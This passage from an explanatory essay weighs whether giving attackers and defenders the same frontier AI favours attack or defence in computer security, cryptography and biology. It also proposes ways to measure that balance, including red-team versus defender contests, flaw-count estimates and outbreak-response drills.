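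Evidence of how many attacks these efforts prevented is much harder to find. Repairing a flaw helps only if an attacker would otherwise have used it. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite an older argument that attackers seldom know about the flaws that defenders find. If so, most repairs change little. Their model gives the same result at low levels of effort. When each side finds 10 of 100 flaws, the defender's work deprives the attacker of only one. Better evidence would come from comparing break-ins at organizations that had early access with those at similar organizations that did not.

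The head start is also short. In 2025, open models were six to ten months behind the leading ones in AISI's tests of hacking ability. The gap later shrank to about four months on narrow tasks and seven on simulated networks, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Haigh expects open models to match the Astra models' hacking abilities during 2027.

Several months of early access is plenty of time to install a software update, and the NCSC wants organizations to install urgent ones within hours. But it may be far too little time to replace old equipment that can't be updated. In the terms of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, early access increases the defender's effort before the attacker's, but defenders benefit only as fast as they can make repairs.

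### A weakness that takes longer to repair

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had independently found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that internet users rely on, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were there from the start and did not come from software bugs. They don't affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies said they were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies told the US government first and are not publishing their methods. They also brought forward their own switch to the newer standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

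Knowing how to carry out an attack did not protect the companies from it. They still have to replace their own systems, as does everyone else who relies on the affected cryptography. Publishing their methods would have given everyone equal access, but this would have favoured attack for months, because attackers could have used the methods at once while defenders were still replacing their systems. And if the weaknesses let an attacker read encrypted messages, replacing the systems won't protect messages that have already been recorded.

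However, defenders had the advantage that the people who found the weaknesses wanted them repaired, and that replacement standards were already available. The companies expect that others could make similar discoveries, and note that labs outside America are also doing such research. Secrecy therefore gives defenders more time to switch to the replacement standards, but they still need to switch.

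### Biology

A group that learns its rival has made a dangerous pathogen does not become safer by making one too, except perhaps by threatening to retaliate. It needs ways to detect the disease, protect people from infection and treat those who fall ill. Tabarrok begins with an imagined online argument in which one person warns that AI will help anyone make bioweapons, and another replies that they can ask their own AI for a vaccine.

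An AI that understood the pathogen might well design a vaccine quickly. But people would still have to test it, manufacture it and deliver it to billions of people, some of whom would refuse it, while the disease spread by itself. If infections double every five days and a response takes 100 days, one case has become about a million by the time the response begins. If early detection let the response begin 25 days sooner, that number would fall by a factor of 32. Protective equipment and clean indoor air can also make a large difference, and people can prepare both without knowing which pathogen will appear. But people can't undo the deaths that happen before the response, so biology is the hardest domain for the argument that defenders can repair what they lose.

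### Measuring the balance

Most current tests measure attack alone. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for computer security if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. The threshold doesn't cover how well the same model could protect those systems. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to test its next simulated network from two starting positions, one outside and one inside. That should separate how hard it is to get in from how hard it is to move around afterwards, but a test of the balance between attack and defence would also need active defenders.

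Researchers could give the same model to a team attacking a computer network and a team defending it, then repeat the contest with increasingly large budgets for both. If the attackers' success rate rose with the budgets, the contest would be in the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where greater investment by both sides favours attack. If the rate fell, equal access to better AI would be helping the defence. The defenders should also have to keep the network running for its users, as real defenders do.

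A second useful figure is the number of flaws left in a system. Suppose two teams search separately and find 50 flaws each. If 25 are on both lists, the system probably has about 50 × 50 / 25 = 100 flaws, and each team has found half of them, the share at which the attacker's advantage peaks. If 45 are on both lists, the total is about 56, and more searching should help the defender. This estimate assumes the teams' discoveries are independent. Two teams with the same AI might agree only because they miss the same difficult flaws, so researchers should also hide some known flaws in the system and check how many each team finds.

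The speed of repair matters as much as the number of flaws. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* warns that AI is shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its first use in an attack. Governments could publish that time alongside the time organizations take to install repairs. They could also track whether programmers, who increasingly use AI, are adding flaws faster than anyone removes them.

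Nobody can safely stage a full contest between attack and defence in biology, but health agencies can measure how long they take to notice an unusual outbreak, and run drills to find out how soon a new vaccine or treatment could reach most people. If those times stay much longer than a disease takes to spread around the world, giving everyone the same AI will not make defence as easy as attack.
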